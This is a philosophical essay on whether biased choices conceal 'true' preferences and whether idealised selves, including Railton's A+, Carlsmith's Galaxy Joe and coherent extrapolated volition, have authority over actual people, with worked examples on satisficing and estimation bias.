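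This last point proves less than it seems to. The same mechanics can explain a slow clock and an accurate one, but the slow clock is still wrong. Similarly, calling a choice an error is an evaluation, which doesn't have to help explain the choice. But we can only call the clock slow because we know the time from elsewhere. If Joe's true preference is a matter of his own judgement, and his judgement moves with his attention, we have nothing comparable to check it against. Nor can we ask which lunch would leave him happier with his life, because people's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

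The two-system picture fits some people better than it fits Joe. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be a reasonable model of drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail, or former users who avoid places that might tempt them. Unlike most cafeteria customers, these people are already struggling against part of themselves.

### Tidying the data

Infante and colleagues suspect that economists came to believe in hidden preferences because of how they build models. Many models in behavioural economics start from standard theory and add a number for each psychological influence. Setting those numbers back to their standard values then looks like removing errors. In one such model, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, each feature of a product has a constant true weight for the consumer, and whatever stands out distorts it. An economist who used this model could recover the true weights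 from enough of a consumer's choices, but she would find them constant because she had assumed they were.

After the correction, the patient with the bad knee seems to have answered as if he overestimated the danger of the operation. But he was given the probabilities in the survey, and if we had asked him how likely he was to die, he would have said 1 per cent. Expected utility theory often roughly predicts what people choose, but this does not mean that they reason by calculating expected utilities and sometimes make mistakes.

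Infante and colleagues propose an alternative reading, in which the doctor is tidying the data. They compare her with an economist whose model of unemployment gives every job seeker one home. Real people may have two addresses or none, so the economist assigns each of them one, more or less arbitrarily. Doing so doesn't show her where a homeless man really lives. Similarly, a doctor who has to act quickly may need a consistent set of numbers, and may reasonably choose the set that best fits what the patient said. Bleichrodt and his co-authors sometimes defend their method in this modest way, and they admit that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial.

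On the modest reading, the doctor can tell the family that an operation is the best decision she can make with the answers she has, but not that it is what the patient really wanted, because on his own figures he would have refused.

### The sugar binges

Hausman agrees that people have no inner rational agent, but denies that purifying their preferences requires one. In his example, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, but sometimes goes on sugar binges and deeply regrets them. Hausman argues that we can infer from these ordinary facts that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets. If Joe chooses cake over fruit, we can say that he would have preferred the fruit had his reasoning not been flawed.

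Infante and colleagues object to the loaded word "binges" and describe Joe more fully. He cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, such as a creamy cake when he is hungry. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, but thinks people can be slaves to them. When he is not hungry and sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he weighs the same things and chooses the cake. If he had brought only enough money for the fruit, he would have regretted that instead.

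To conclude that Joe truly prefers fruit, Hausman has to trust Joe's judgement at the mirror more than his judgement in the cafeteria. A supporter of purification privately suggested to Infante and colleagues that we should ask Joe which situation best represents his true self. They answer that Joe's view of his true self probably depends on the situation too.

Hausman also suggests observing people's choices in experiments that present the options without bias. But two equally neutral methods can give opposite results. People sometimes choose one of two options and put a higher price on the other, which psychologists call preference reversal. Choosing and pricing seem to involve different mental operations, and neither is obviously the biased one.

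The reply to Hausman changes his example. Someone who regrets the cake in the queue, at the table and at the mirror differs from the man whom Infante and colleagues describe, and such people exist. We don't need to assume a hidden agent to know what they prefer, because they say the same thing in every situation and then fail to act on it. Hausman is right about them, but he has not shown that most people whose choices change with how food is displayed are like this.

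*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* offers a way to pick out such people. An agent may have a plan for what to consume, based on a commitment that she endorses, feels strongly about and keeps over time. Choices that fit this plan express values-based preferences. A Joe who gave up sugar after his father's heart attack would have such a preference, and eating the cake would go against it. A Joe who only means to eat fairly well can have a slice today without abandoning his plan. The paper does not claim that values-based preferences cover every choice, and they would not help with the second Joe.

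### Defining the preferences without the agent

Infante and colleagues treat a preference as rational if it comes from the right kind of reasoning. Anyone who defines purified preferences by this standard, called procedural rationality, has to say where in the person the reasoning takes place. Structural rationality, by contrast, concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together. A man who believes that today is Sunday, that the bank shuts on Sundays and that the bank is open now has inconsistent beliefs, however he acquired them. If a friend points this out and he gives up one of the three, his beliefs become consistent, even though the friend did the reasoning.

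A defender of purification can use this second idea to avoid assuming that an inner agent exists. Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if all his attitudes fitted together but otherwise differed as little as possible from his actual attitudes. Fumagalli (2025) answers the charge similarly in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He requires a person's preferences to be well informed and reasonably consistent, and we can check whether they are without knowing what mental process produced them.

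This answers the complaint about psychology well. It also removes the fifth premise, because we don't have to assume that Joe could reason his way to the purified preferences himself. Whether the definition gives only one answer is a harder test.

Structural rationality requires that if Joe intends to reach a goal, and believes that some means is necessary and up to him, he also intends to take that means. Suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires fruit today, and knows that he can have it, but intends to take the cake. He could resolve the conflict with a single change, either by intending to take the fruit instead or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Both versions of Joe are coherent, and at first sight both are equally close to the real one.

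We can try to break the tie by looking at the rest of Joe's life. If he has joined a gym and booked a check-up, giving up on health would create new conflicts with those plans, and we would have to change much more. That is a reason to favour fruit, but it applies only when other commitments depend on the one in question. Suppose a woman would demand $7 to sell a mug she owned, but would take $3 instead of the mug if offered a choice between them. She could lower the first figure, raise the second or settle on $5 for both, and nothing else in her life would have to change.

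A defender could also appeal to general knowledge, such as that health is usually good for people. This may be sensible if preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person, as Hausman believes, because other evidence can then break the tie. But the tie was between two accounts of what Joe wants, and general knowledge is information about people in general. According to step 2, biases make Joe depart from his own values, so the standard has to come from him.

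The answer can also change quickly. If Joe eats the cake and then gives up his resolution, the nearest coherent version of him eats cake. An adviser who could have recommended fruit on Monday would have to recommend cake on Tuesday, although Joe had learned nothing new about either.

### Partial rankings

Thoma thinks much of the trouble comes from an ambiguity in the term "true preferences". It could mean mental states that people actually have but fail to act on. Every context-dependent choice would then be a case of weakness of will, which is not a believable description of someone who gives Allais's answers. The term could also mean the preferences people would have under better conditions, which may have little to do with what they want now. If Thoma already had all the information in the world, she might no longer wish to read or learn anything, but it would be a mistake to conclude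 that reading does nothing for her today.

Thoma's solution is to start from more basic desires about the features of options, such as taste and health, and to see preferences as what people construct from these desires when they have to choose. A preference is then mistaken if it fails to serve the desires behind it. When the desires are too vague to determine a single ranking, more than one is acceptable. Thoma uses this to defend Bernheim and Rangel's method. If Joe takes the fruit over the stale sandwich every time, this suggests that the fruit ranks higher on any weighting of his desires that he would accept. If his choice between cake and fruit varies, and he has misunderstood nothing, we should say that neither is better for him.

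A search for inconsistent choices would miss a bias that affects every choice. The woman at the office, for example, might seem to have a steady preference for staying late. Bernheim also counts a choice as a mistake if the person understands her options in a way that conflicts with information she has, and would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding. A log of the woman's past tasks would reveal such a conflict.

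Fumagalli also rejects the demand for complete information and unlimited intelligence, and thinks that economists can often find a range when they cannot find a single figure. If we apply this to the mugs, a person's valuation might lie between about $3 and $7. Supplying mugs at a cost of $2 each would then be worthwhile, supplying them at $9 would not, and at $5 the method would give no answer. Fumagalli believes that people are rarely so inconsistent that the method fails, partly because experiments show them correcting intransitive choices. That evidence is weaker than he suggests, since many of the people whom Herweg and colleagues tested in Bonn deliberately kept their intransitive choices. But his method could still work, because finding a range does not require people to resolve every conflict between their choices.

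Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists have to assume certain values before they can draw any conclusion about a person's welfare, and that they have to state which ones. Two such values are that whatever a person chooses is best for him, and that what is best for him does not depend on irrelevant features of the situation. An economist can hold both as long as Joe chooses the same food from every display. If he takes cake from one display and fruit from another, she has to give up one of the values, and she cannot work out which by observing him further.

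Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose deferring to a person's choice only if he knows about the irrelevant influences on it. The cafeteria could put up a sign saying that most people take what is at the front. If Joe reads it and still takes the cake, we have more reason to respect his choice. This seems a fair test for a cafeteria, but it is not enough for an addict who knows what triggers his craving and gives in anyway. The proposal tries to improve the conditions in which Joe chooses instead of searching for his hidden preference.

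Kolmar, in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, goes further and argues that nobody can infer welfare from behaviour without assuming something about what people should value. Kolmar identifies five points where behaviour alone doesn't settle the inference. One is how to divide the world into alternatives, which was also Bacharach's worry about the cake at the front and the cake at the back.

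### Values without exact weights

Joe's case is compatible with step 1, that people have fairly stable values. He cares about health and pleasure both at the mirror and in the cafeteria, but he may not have a fixed rate at which he would trade one for the other. The proposal as Turchin describes it needs something close to such a rate, because constant values that leave many choices open cannot guide a person consistently through all of them.

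Step 2 can be true even when the weights are vague. Suppose another customer's weight on enjoyment lies between 0.4 and 0.5. That whole range is below 5/9, so the fruit is better for her. But she has heard that fruit is hardly healthier than cake, so she scores it 3 for health instead of 7. The cake then comes out ahead overall at any weight above 0.2, and she takes it. We can know that her choice departs from her values without knowing her exact weight or imagining a perfect reasoner inside her.

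The same goes for the woman at the office and her bad estimates, if bedtime matters more to her than the extra work on any weighting she would accept. The case is different when she knows she will be late but stays because a client's message is open in front of her. If bedtime and the work matter so nearly equally to her that an open message can decide between them, she may have had no earlier ranking to restore.

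## Whether an idealised self has authority over the actual person

If the woman at the office has no settled ranking of bedtime and work, she could ask how she would rank them if she knew everything relevant to the choice. Many philosophers think that what is good for a person is what an idealised self would want for her, meaning a hypothetical version of her with better information and reasoning. Step 6 relies on a similar idea, because it claims that a person has reason to accept what remains after debiasing as her own values. The woman can fairly ask why the wishes of someone who doesn't exist, and who differs from her in many ways, should count for more than her actual wishes.

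### From cognitive psychotherapy to advice

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at a suitable time, without anyone telling her what is worth wanting, and her desires either survive or fade. Suppose a man wants to be a barrister only because his father admired barristers. If the wish would fade once he kept picturing a barrister's ordinary working day, Brandt would call it irrational.

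*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt as saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that "repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". The book objects that "actually" adds nothing, because Brandt is still talking about what would happen under a treatment that people haven't had. This objection is weak by itself, since we often know what would happen in circumstances that never arise, for example that a lump of sugar would dissolve if somebody dropped it into tea. But Brandt's test has an odd result. If no fact about spiders could reduce a woman's terror of them, her wish to avoid them would count as rational, even if she longed to be rid of it.

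Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks the idealised self for advice instead. He imagines that an actual person, A, gains unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless reasoning about means and ends, and complete knowledge of his own mind, body, history and circumstances. Railton calls this improved person A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual position, rather than what A+ himself currently wants. Roughly, something is good for A if and only if A+ would choose it for him in this way.

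Railton gives the example of Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His idealised self, Lonnie-Plus, knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking clear fluids and how soon they would help. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to choose the clear fluids.

It matters that Lonnie-Plus is an adviser, not an example to copy. An expert skier might love the steepest slope on the mountain but would tell the beginner she once was to keep off it. Railton makes a point much like Thoma's about reading. A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, but he can still want A to have it.

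Asking the idealised self for advice does not remove every distortion. One example, from someone in a philosophy class, is a man whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent. His idealised self might well keep this desire. To that self, becoming the actual man would mean a huge loss of intelligence, so he might want the actual man to die, even though the actual man has lost no intelligence. Railton foresaw this general kind of problem. He compares it to how asking people about their preferences can change them, and says we need a "perturbation theory" to allow for such effects.

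Railton thinks that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and his situation, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them. Lonnie-Plus wants this because he knows those facts, which gives him an authority much like a good doctor's. Railton expects that a person who became vividly convinced that his informed self would not want him to have a desire would feel this as a reason against acting on it. He accepts that this response may be "merely psychological", and he doesn't claim that logic obliges anyone to obey. His account therefore depends on people caring what their idealised selves would say.

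### The same idea for the whole of humanity

Yudkowsky's plan for a powerful AI, coherent extrapolated volition, applies a similar idea to everyone. The AI would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were" (quoted in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*). It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, find the wishes on which people converge, and pursue those.

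Yudkowsky's proposal requires more than Railton's. Lonnie-Plus has Lonnie's character with better information, while Yudkowsky's idealised people also have the characters they wish they had. They must also agree with one another. To anyone who doubts that they would, Yudkowsky replies that the AI should act only where people's wishes cohere. If everyone would want an end to malaria but would disagree about how far children should obey their parents, the AI would work on malaria and take no side on obedience.

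Lonnie can hear the advice to drink clear fluids, ask why, and order the milk anyway. But under coherent extrapolated volition, a powerful AI acts on its prediction of what people's idealised selves would want, so people may have no chance to reject wishes they find baffling. This makes it much more important that the idealised selves have real authority. According to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it in 2004, but no replacement has won wide acceptance.

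### Why correct desires at all?

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how easily small corrections lead to enormous ones. Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly believes she is allergic to them, so she seems to be making a mistake. Dave is lonely and would love to have a cat but has never thought of getting one, so he seems to be missing something too. Other people would have to hear an opera before they could want to go to one, or become more patient before they could enjoy being parents. If we correct for all of this, we end up with an adviser who has every fact, every experience and the ideal character.

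Versions of a person with different characters would approve of different lives, and nobody can say which character is ideal without already knowing what makes a life go well. Noggle remarks, for example, that he might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, and might leave philosophy for business school if he became more worldly.

The philosopher David Enoch thinks the trouble starts with the first correction, which he compares to repairing a watch. A watch can be wrong only because the time does not depend on what it shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to repair it. Enoch is criticising philosophers who say that things are good for us because we want them. In their view, a person's desires are like a watch that sets the time, so it is hard to see why these philosophers would want to correct desires. If they leave Lonnie's desires uncorrected,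 they have to say that milk is good for him, but if they correct them, they seem to admit that there is a standard of what is good for him apart from his desires.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that there is an independent fact to get right, but it concerns what the option is like, not how good it is. Suppose researchers want to find out which ice cream someone likes best. They would make sure that she is equally hungry for each tasting and that no toothpaste lingers on her tongue. They can do this without any idea which flavour she ought to like best, because the aim is only that she should taste the ice cream as it is. Sobel also describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. Enoch was not persuaded,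 and restated his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer seems right for the cases he describes. It explains why we should consult a Lonnie who knows about dehydration, and why the woman at the office should consult a log of how long her tasks take. But it supports only corrections that help someone understand the options. Other idealised selves are also calm, sympathetic or perfectly consistent, and Sobel's answer does not support adding these traits unless a person needs them to understand what she is choosing.

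### When the adviser cares about different things

An idealised adviser may need abilities that the actual person lacks. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser must be able to feel for them, an ability the woman herself may lack. The adviser will then probably want her to be gentler, but she may not care what the adviser wants because she does not share this sympathy. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie. Noggle quotes another critic who thinks a person could reasonably respond to any such adviser by asking "So what?"

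Rosati's objection is serious for people who ground value in desire, because they were attracted to the idea by the thought that a person's good has to matter to her. If she doesn't care about the adviser's wishes, the theory no longer meets that requirement.

One reply is that a good isn't alien to us merely because we don't know about it. Sobel points out that someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may love it once she does, and that it would be very odd to avoid asking local people about restaurants for fear of forming desires that weren't one's own. But a visitor who follows a local recommendation still judges the food by her own taste. She would have more reason to hesitate if the local people offered to change her sense of taste before she ate, and Rosati's adviser has undergone a change of this sort.

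Norlin replies that Rosati's argument works only against accounts on which the adviser knows everything. If the adviser knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing, the two will be much more alike. Norlin also says that whether ordinary people would care what an ideal adviser wanted for them is an empirical question. Some clearly would. The woman who criticises her friends may have no sympathy for them and still want them to keep inviting her to dinner. An adviser who told her that the invitations were about to stop would be appealing to something she already cares about.

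Noggle tries to keep this connection by distinguishing the central concerns that make someone who she is from more peripheral ones. He thinks a person's well-being belongs to her in particular, unlike truth, which is the same for everybody. On this approach, a parent whose children are at the centre of her life could dismiss an adviser who had lost all interest in them, however much the adviser knew, but she could not as easily dismiss advice about her taste in coffee. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the adviser's authority depend on the actual person's concerns, and some people's central concerns conflict.

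### Whether one viewpoint can take in every life

Even a sympathetic adviser may be unable to understand everything at once. Sobel, Rosati and Velleman (*Brandt's Definition of Good*, 1988) all doubted that anyone could have a perfect forecast of what each possible life would be like. Sobel gives the example of an adviser comparing all the first kisses a woman might have had. The adviser would need to know what each kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone, but could experience only one of them that way.

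Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, sets out Sobel's full 1994 argument as a series of options. If the adviser does not live the lives she compares, she misses whatever people can learn only by experience. If she lives them one after another, her memories of the earlier lives change what the later ones are like. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each as an ordinary person would, but she then makes a separate judgement from inside each life. These judgements may conflict, and she has no further viewpoint from which to combine them.

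Rosati makes a similar point about character with an example, described by Norlin, of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Most people could fully appreciate either life only if they already had a personality suited to it. Someone who could adopt both personalities at will might have no personality of her own that would lead her to prefer one life to the other.

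The most direct reply is that these arguments expect too much. *Against utilitarianism* notes that Sobel's argument requires the adviser never to make a mistake. Rice's theorem shows that no program can work out, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property, such as whether it will ever stop. We could therefore imagine a bomb that will destroy a planet if a certain program stops, and no adviser could be sure of giving the right advice about every such bomb. This would be a problem for any moral theory, so if we don't reject all of them because of it, we shouldn't reject idealised selves for being fallible either.

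An adviser who may make mistakes has more ways to judge lives. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and settling ties with a system of points, and accepts that the ranking will be accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can know enough facts about a life to judge it without taking the point of view of the person living it. One reader imagines that Alice spends a day with a good book while angry baboons beat Bob up, and we hardly need to have lived both days to know that Alice's was better.

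These replies show that many lives are comparable, but people don't need an ideal adviser for the easy comparisons. The woman at the office already knows that she would rather keep her job than meet the baboons. She wants help choosing between more evenings with her daughter and more work that she loves, and a small error in the adviser's understanding of either life could reverse the advice. Another reader of *Against utilitarianism* thinks we should accept that some lives are incomparable, just as we accept that some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help her choose between the two lives.

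### Ideal selves who disagree

The philosopher Horne argues that most people have many ideal selves, who give conflicting advice. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants good health, close relationships and interesting work, but most of all wants to protect the environment. With full information, she might become a conservationist on a remote island, a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or a banker in Brussels who invests in green technology. Each life would satisfy her desires about equally well.

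Another version of Greenie starts from the same desires but blows up coal-fired power stations. She loves her comrades, enjoys planning the attacks and has never felt a stronger sense of purpose. Most of us think she has gone badly wrong, but people who ground value in desire can't show this merely by saying that violence is wrong. They would have to find something in Greenie's own desires that counts against the attacks.

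Perhaps a single ideal self could appreciate all these lives, but she might then find several equally good and be unable to advise Greenie which to choose. If no single self could appreciate them all, Greenie has several advisers, including a saboteur who thinks the conservationist is comfortable and useless, and a conservationist who is horrified by the saboteur.

Railton noticed the milder form of this problem, in which A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing on A's behalf. He says this would make A's good plural without making it a doubtful notion. This is a good answer for the biologist and the banker. Greenie could toss a coin and neither adviser would think she had ruined her life, though Horne finds a coin toss a poor way to settle something so important. Railton's answer doesn't help with the conservationist and the saboteur, because each thinks following the other's advice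 would be a disaster.

Horne considers a democratic solution and one modelled on trusteeship, but concludes that Greenie's actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self to grant authority to. This may well be how thoughtful people decide, since many of us ask what sort of person we want to become. But it reverses what step 6 requires. If Greenie should listen to the conservationist only because she chose her as an adviser, the conservationist's authority comes from the actual Greenie, with all her biases and limited information.

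### An adviser with a brain the size of a galaxy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once thought that his values were probably whatever an idealised version of himself would value. He came to doubt this partly by imagining that version in detail. A being with anything close to full information would need far more memory than any human has, so he pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls Galaxy Joe.

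Galaxy Joe shows the actual Joe his favourite world. It is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says that it is a little like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says that the closest short answer is probably no. Joe can create either this world or one where happy puppies play in the grass. Galaxy Joe gravely warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

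The accounts of Brandt, Railton and Sobel give Joe little help. If his preference for the puppies would disappear once he learned enough, Brandt has to call it irrational. Railton would ask what Galaxy Joe wants the actual Joe to want, which Galaxy Joe has already told him. Sobel would point out that Galaxy Joe understands both worlds accurately and Joe doesn't. Yet Joe could accept that he understands far less and still wonder whether Galaxy Joe cares about the right things. Lonnie could test the advice he was given by drinking the clear fluids and seeing whether he felt better. But Joe would have to become Galaxy Joe to appreciate the machines, and he would then no longer be checking the advice by his own standards.

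Carlsmith suggests that Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious that Joe is too limited to see, or that the process of improvement may have replaced Joe's values with others. If values were facts independent of anyone's attitudes, one of these descriptions could simply be true. But on the view Carlsmith is discussing, Joe's values are whatever the right process of improvement would produce, so Carlsmith first needs to know which process is right.

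Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it opened her eyes. An idealised version of her with full information would presumably have read the novel too, and so would be an egoist.

Full information does not settle conflicts between the things Joe wants, so requiring it and nothing else is not enough to choose the process without consulting his attitudes. Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner had the same problem with the cake and the fruit. Someone has to decide how Galaxy Joe should weigh a general principle against a strong feeling about a particular case, or whether he should make up his mind when calm or when emotional. He may want different things depending on whether we give him more sympathy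 or more detachment, and we rely on our own values when we choose between the two.

Joe could instead choose the idealisation process himself. But people disagree about how they would like to improve as much as they do about anything else, and some would choose badly. A man might want a process that protected his current beliefs from all further evidence. If we object that he wouldn't choose this if he were better informed, we are using an idealised version of him to choose how to idealise him. Carlsmith compares this to picking a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the process that produced it doesn't help either, because far too many processes would qualify. If somebody brainwashed Joe into caring only about paperclips, he would approve of the brainwashing because he would believe it had shown him how much paperclips matter.

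Defenders can hope that the choice of process matters little, because most reasonable ones would lead to similar values. Carlsmith agrees that this may be partly true. Hardly any idealised version of Joe that we could take seriously would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats. If nearly all of them reject something, Joe has a strong reason not to do it, even if they disagree about the puppies and the machines. The same could be true of coherent extrapolated volition. A defender can say that even a world chosen at random from those that different idealised versions of humanity would want might be far better than the present one.

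There is little evidence about how far different idealised versions of the same person would agree. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks it plausible that there is no canonical way to scale up a human being. A friend had argued that contradictions in Ngo's preferences, which he can now ignore, would wreck his thinking if his brain were orders of magnitude larger. Ngo replied that a much cleverer mind might still be a loose collection of parts, as ours are. A woman who weighs bedtime and work differently on Monday and Thursday has no fixed weighting to scale up, so whoever makes her cleverer has to choose which day's weighting to start from.

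### Improvement by small approved steps

Galaxy Joe is frightening partly because he is so far from Joe. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Carlsmith, suggests that we may be able to avoid choosing among distant ideal selves by changing in small steps, with each version of ourselves approving the next. Joe would then only have to trust a slightly better-placed version of himself, rather than a mind the size of a galaxy. This version might be safe from extinction and destructive conflict and have more time to think, and could judge the next improvement better than Joe can.

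Most sensible people already try to improve this way. Someone who is exhausted and upset puts off an important decision until she has slept, because she trusts her judgement in the morning more than her judgement now. Railton similarly suggests that we often know how a person's desires would change if she learned one more fact, so a long series of these limited changes might take us from A, the actual person, to A+, her idealised self.

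But a chain of approvals can lead somewhere that the original person would never have approved of. Suppose the woman at the office feels so guilty when she misses her daughter's bedtime that it ruins her evening. Her guilt is 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she would happily reduce it to 75. At 75 she feels a little better, and thinks that losing another five points would be an improvement too. If every version of her approves the next five-point reduction, her guilt reaches 5 after fifteen steps, and by then she misses most bedtimes and hardly notices.

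The woman who started the process would be appalled. Suppose she would never have agreed to let her guilt fall below 40, because she thinks a mother who felt less than that would not love her daughter enough. The ninth step takes her from 40 to 35. She would have refused it, but the choice is made by the version of her who is already at 40, and 35 looks fine to that version. The first woman can approve of the second, and the second of the third, without the first approving of the third. Height is different, because if each person in a line is taller than the one before, the last must be taller than the first.

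Letting the first woman veto any step would fix this by stopping her guilt at 40, where she wants it, but it would also prevent the correction of mistakes. A man might grow up believing that foreigners are dishonest, then work with them for twenty years, make friends and find that they are no less honest than his neighbours. He might eventually marry a woman his younger self would have despised. His younger self would have vetoed this if he had foreseen it, and few of us think he should have been able to.

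The man's younger self already wanted his beliefs about foreigners to be true. At each step he learned something that counted by his own standards, so he had reason to accept the result, even though he would have hated to hear about it in advance. The woman learned no facts as her guilt lessened. Each step only changed how much she cared, so she has no similar reason to accept the result.

Many important steps both inform a person and change what they care about. A man who becomes a father learns what it is like to have a child, but he also starts to love the child, and we can't remove the love and keep only the information. The order of such experiences can matter too, which is a problem for Railton's suggestion. He admits that his long series of small changes leads to a definite A+ only if the order makes no difference in the end, and calls this "a big 'if'". Someone who first spends a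 year in a monastery may never want to try a career in finance, and vice versa. Two people who start differently could each approve of every step they take and still end up with very different values.

Christiano acknowledges much of this. He says the simple version of his method loses its value once it has dealt with the most obvious and urgent problems. After that we have to decide which kinds of improvement are best, and he thinks even apparently simple decisions involve values, because different processes could favour different sides of a person. His method is therefore a good way for the woman to get some sleep before she makes up her mind, but it does not guarantee that she should accept whatever she would think after a thousand such steps.

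### Taking advice from someone better informed

Step 6 holds best where an adviser can explain the advice in terms of something the person already cares about. If the woman's better-informed self tells her that tonight's task will take ninety minutes, she has good reason to believe it, because she wants to be home for bedtime and wants her estimates to be right. If the adviser says she would be happier in the job with shorter hours, she can ask why, and perhaps test the advice by working shorter hours for a month. She doesn't have to regard the adviser as her true self to find this useful, and a good friend who knew as much would have nearly the same authority.

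The woman may also have reason to accept some of her idealised self's advice before she understands it, as patients do when they trust a surgeon. But patients can find out how often the surgeon's operations succeed, and they agree with the surgeon about what counts as success. If her idealised self told her to give up her daughter for something she could not imagine, she would have no record of success to check and no agreed standard to judge the advice by. She would not have enough reason to follow it just because this being had once been like her and had approved every change along the way.

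Carlsmith concludes that a person has to decide for herself how far to defer to her idealised selves. He mentions a friend who was distressed to think that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort in *Harry Potter*. Carlsmith answers that his friend may reject that self, and any part of himself that would lead to it. People can still be wrong about what they should do. The friend could misjudge the facts, choose poor means to his ends or do something that every reasonable version of him would regret. But if careful reflection could take him in several directions, he will have to choose between them as the person he is now.

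## What it means to say that the unbiased agent is not human

Turchin complains that a wholly rational person with coherent, altruistic values would be "completely non-human". This goes beyond the fear of Carlsmith's friend that reflection might turn him into a villain, because a villain is still a recognisable kind of person. Turchin's phrase could mean that no such agent exists inside us, and the case against an inner rational agent supports this wherever people's values leave a choice open. It could mean that someone who became wholly rational would no longer be the same person, which is close to Rosati's objection to advisers who don't share our concerns. It could also mean that no human brain could work as such a person's would, or that such a person would lack what makes a human life worth having. The last two claims need separate arguments, because whether humans can reach a state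 doesn't determine whether it would be good for them.

### What a brain can manage

Even checking whether a person's beliefs contradict one another can be far too much work. Suppose the beliefs concern a hundred simple facts, each either true or false. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tested a billion combinations a second, looking for one that made all the beliefs true, could take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but people have beliefs about far more than a hundred facts. Expected utility theory also requires them to have probabilities and utilities for whatever might happen.

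The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a theory of rational choice should start from the limits on people's time, knowledge and ability to calculate, an approach he called bounded rationality. Someone with these limits can "satisfice", which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard.

Suppose a man looking for a flat to rent has a list of twenty. Each is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 by his own standards, but he has to visit a flat to learn its score. He deducts two points for the time and effort of each visit. The table shows the average result of three rules he could follow.

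| Rule | Score of the flat he takes | Visits | Cost of visits | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first flat | 50 | 1 | 2 | 48 |
| Take the first flat that scores at least 80 | 90 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
| See all twenty and take the best | 95 | 20 | 40 | 55 |

He should stop at the first flat that scores 80 or more. With a flat at 80, another visit has a one in five chance of finding a better one, and the improvement would average ten points. The visit is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which equals the points he loses by making it. He will often miss the best flat on the list, but he would be worse off if he insisted on finding it. Thinking should also stop when more of it isn't worth the time, so the woman at the office would be foolish to spend half an hour working out how long a ten-minute email will take.

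Stopping early also makes the man inconsistent. If only two flats on his list are good enough, one scoring 85 and the other 90, he will take whichever he sees first. His choice depends on the order of the list, as a diner's may depend on the order of the puddings, yet no other rule would serve him better on average. So a person who makes the best use of limited time will not have all the coherence promised in step 5.

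### Shortcuts and the places where they work

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases are sound shortcuts, or come from the way researchers ask their questions. In problems like the one about Bill, the accountant who may play jazz, people make mistakes much less often when researchers ask how many people out of a hundred fit each description.

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62 per cent of the American students correctly chose San Diego. All of the German students did, although they knew much less about American cities. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, and assumed that the city they recognised was larger. This assumption works because large cities are in the news more often. Relying on recognition works less well for painkillers, because a manufacturer can pay to make its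 brand familiar.

A biased method can even be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose tasks like the one on the woman's desk take 90 minutes on average, but she has done only two of them before. If she averages those two, her estimate has no systematic error, but it depends heavily on luck. If she uses the average for all the hundreds of tasks in her log, which is 80 minutes, her estimate for this kind of task will always be too low by ten minutes. Statisticians add the two sources of error together:

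average squared error = bias² + variance

If the times for such tasks have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the average of two has a variance of 30²/2 = 450, or a typical error of about 21 minutes. The biased estimate has a squared error of about 10² = 100, or a typical error of ten minutes. A debiaser who made her switch to the unbiased method would make her estimates worse.

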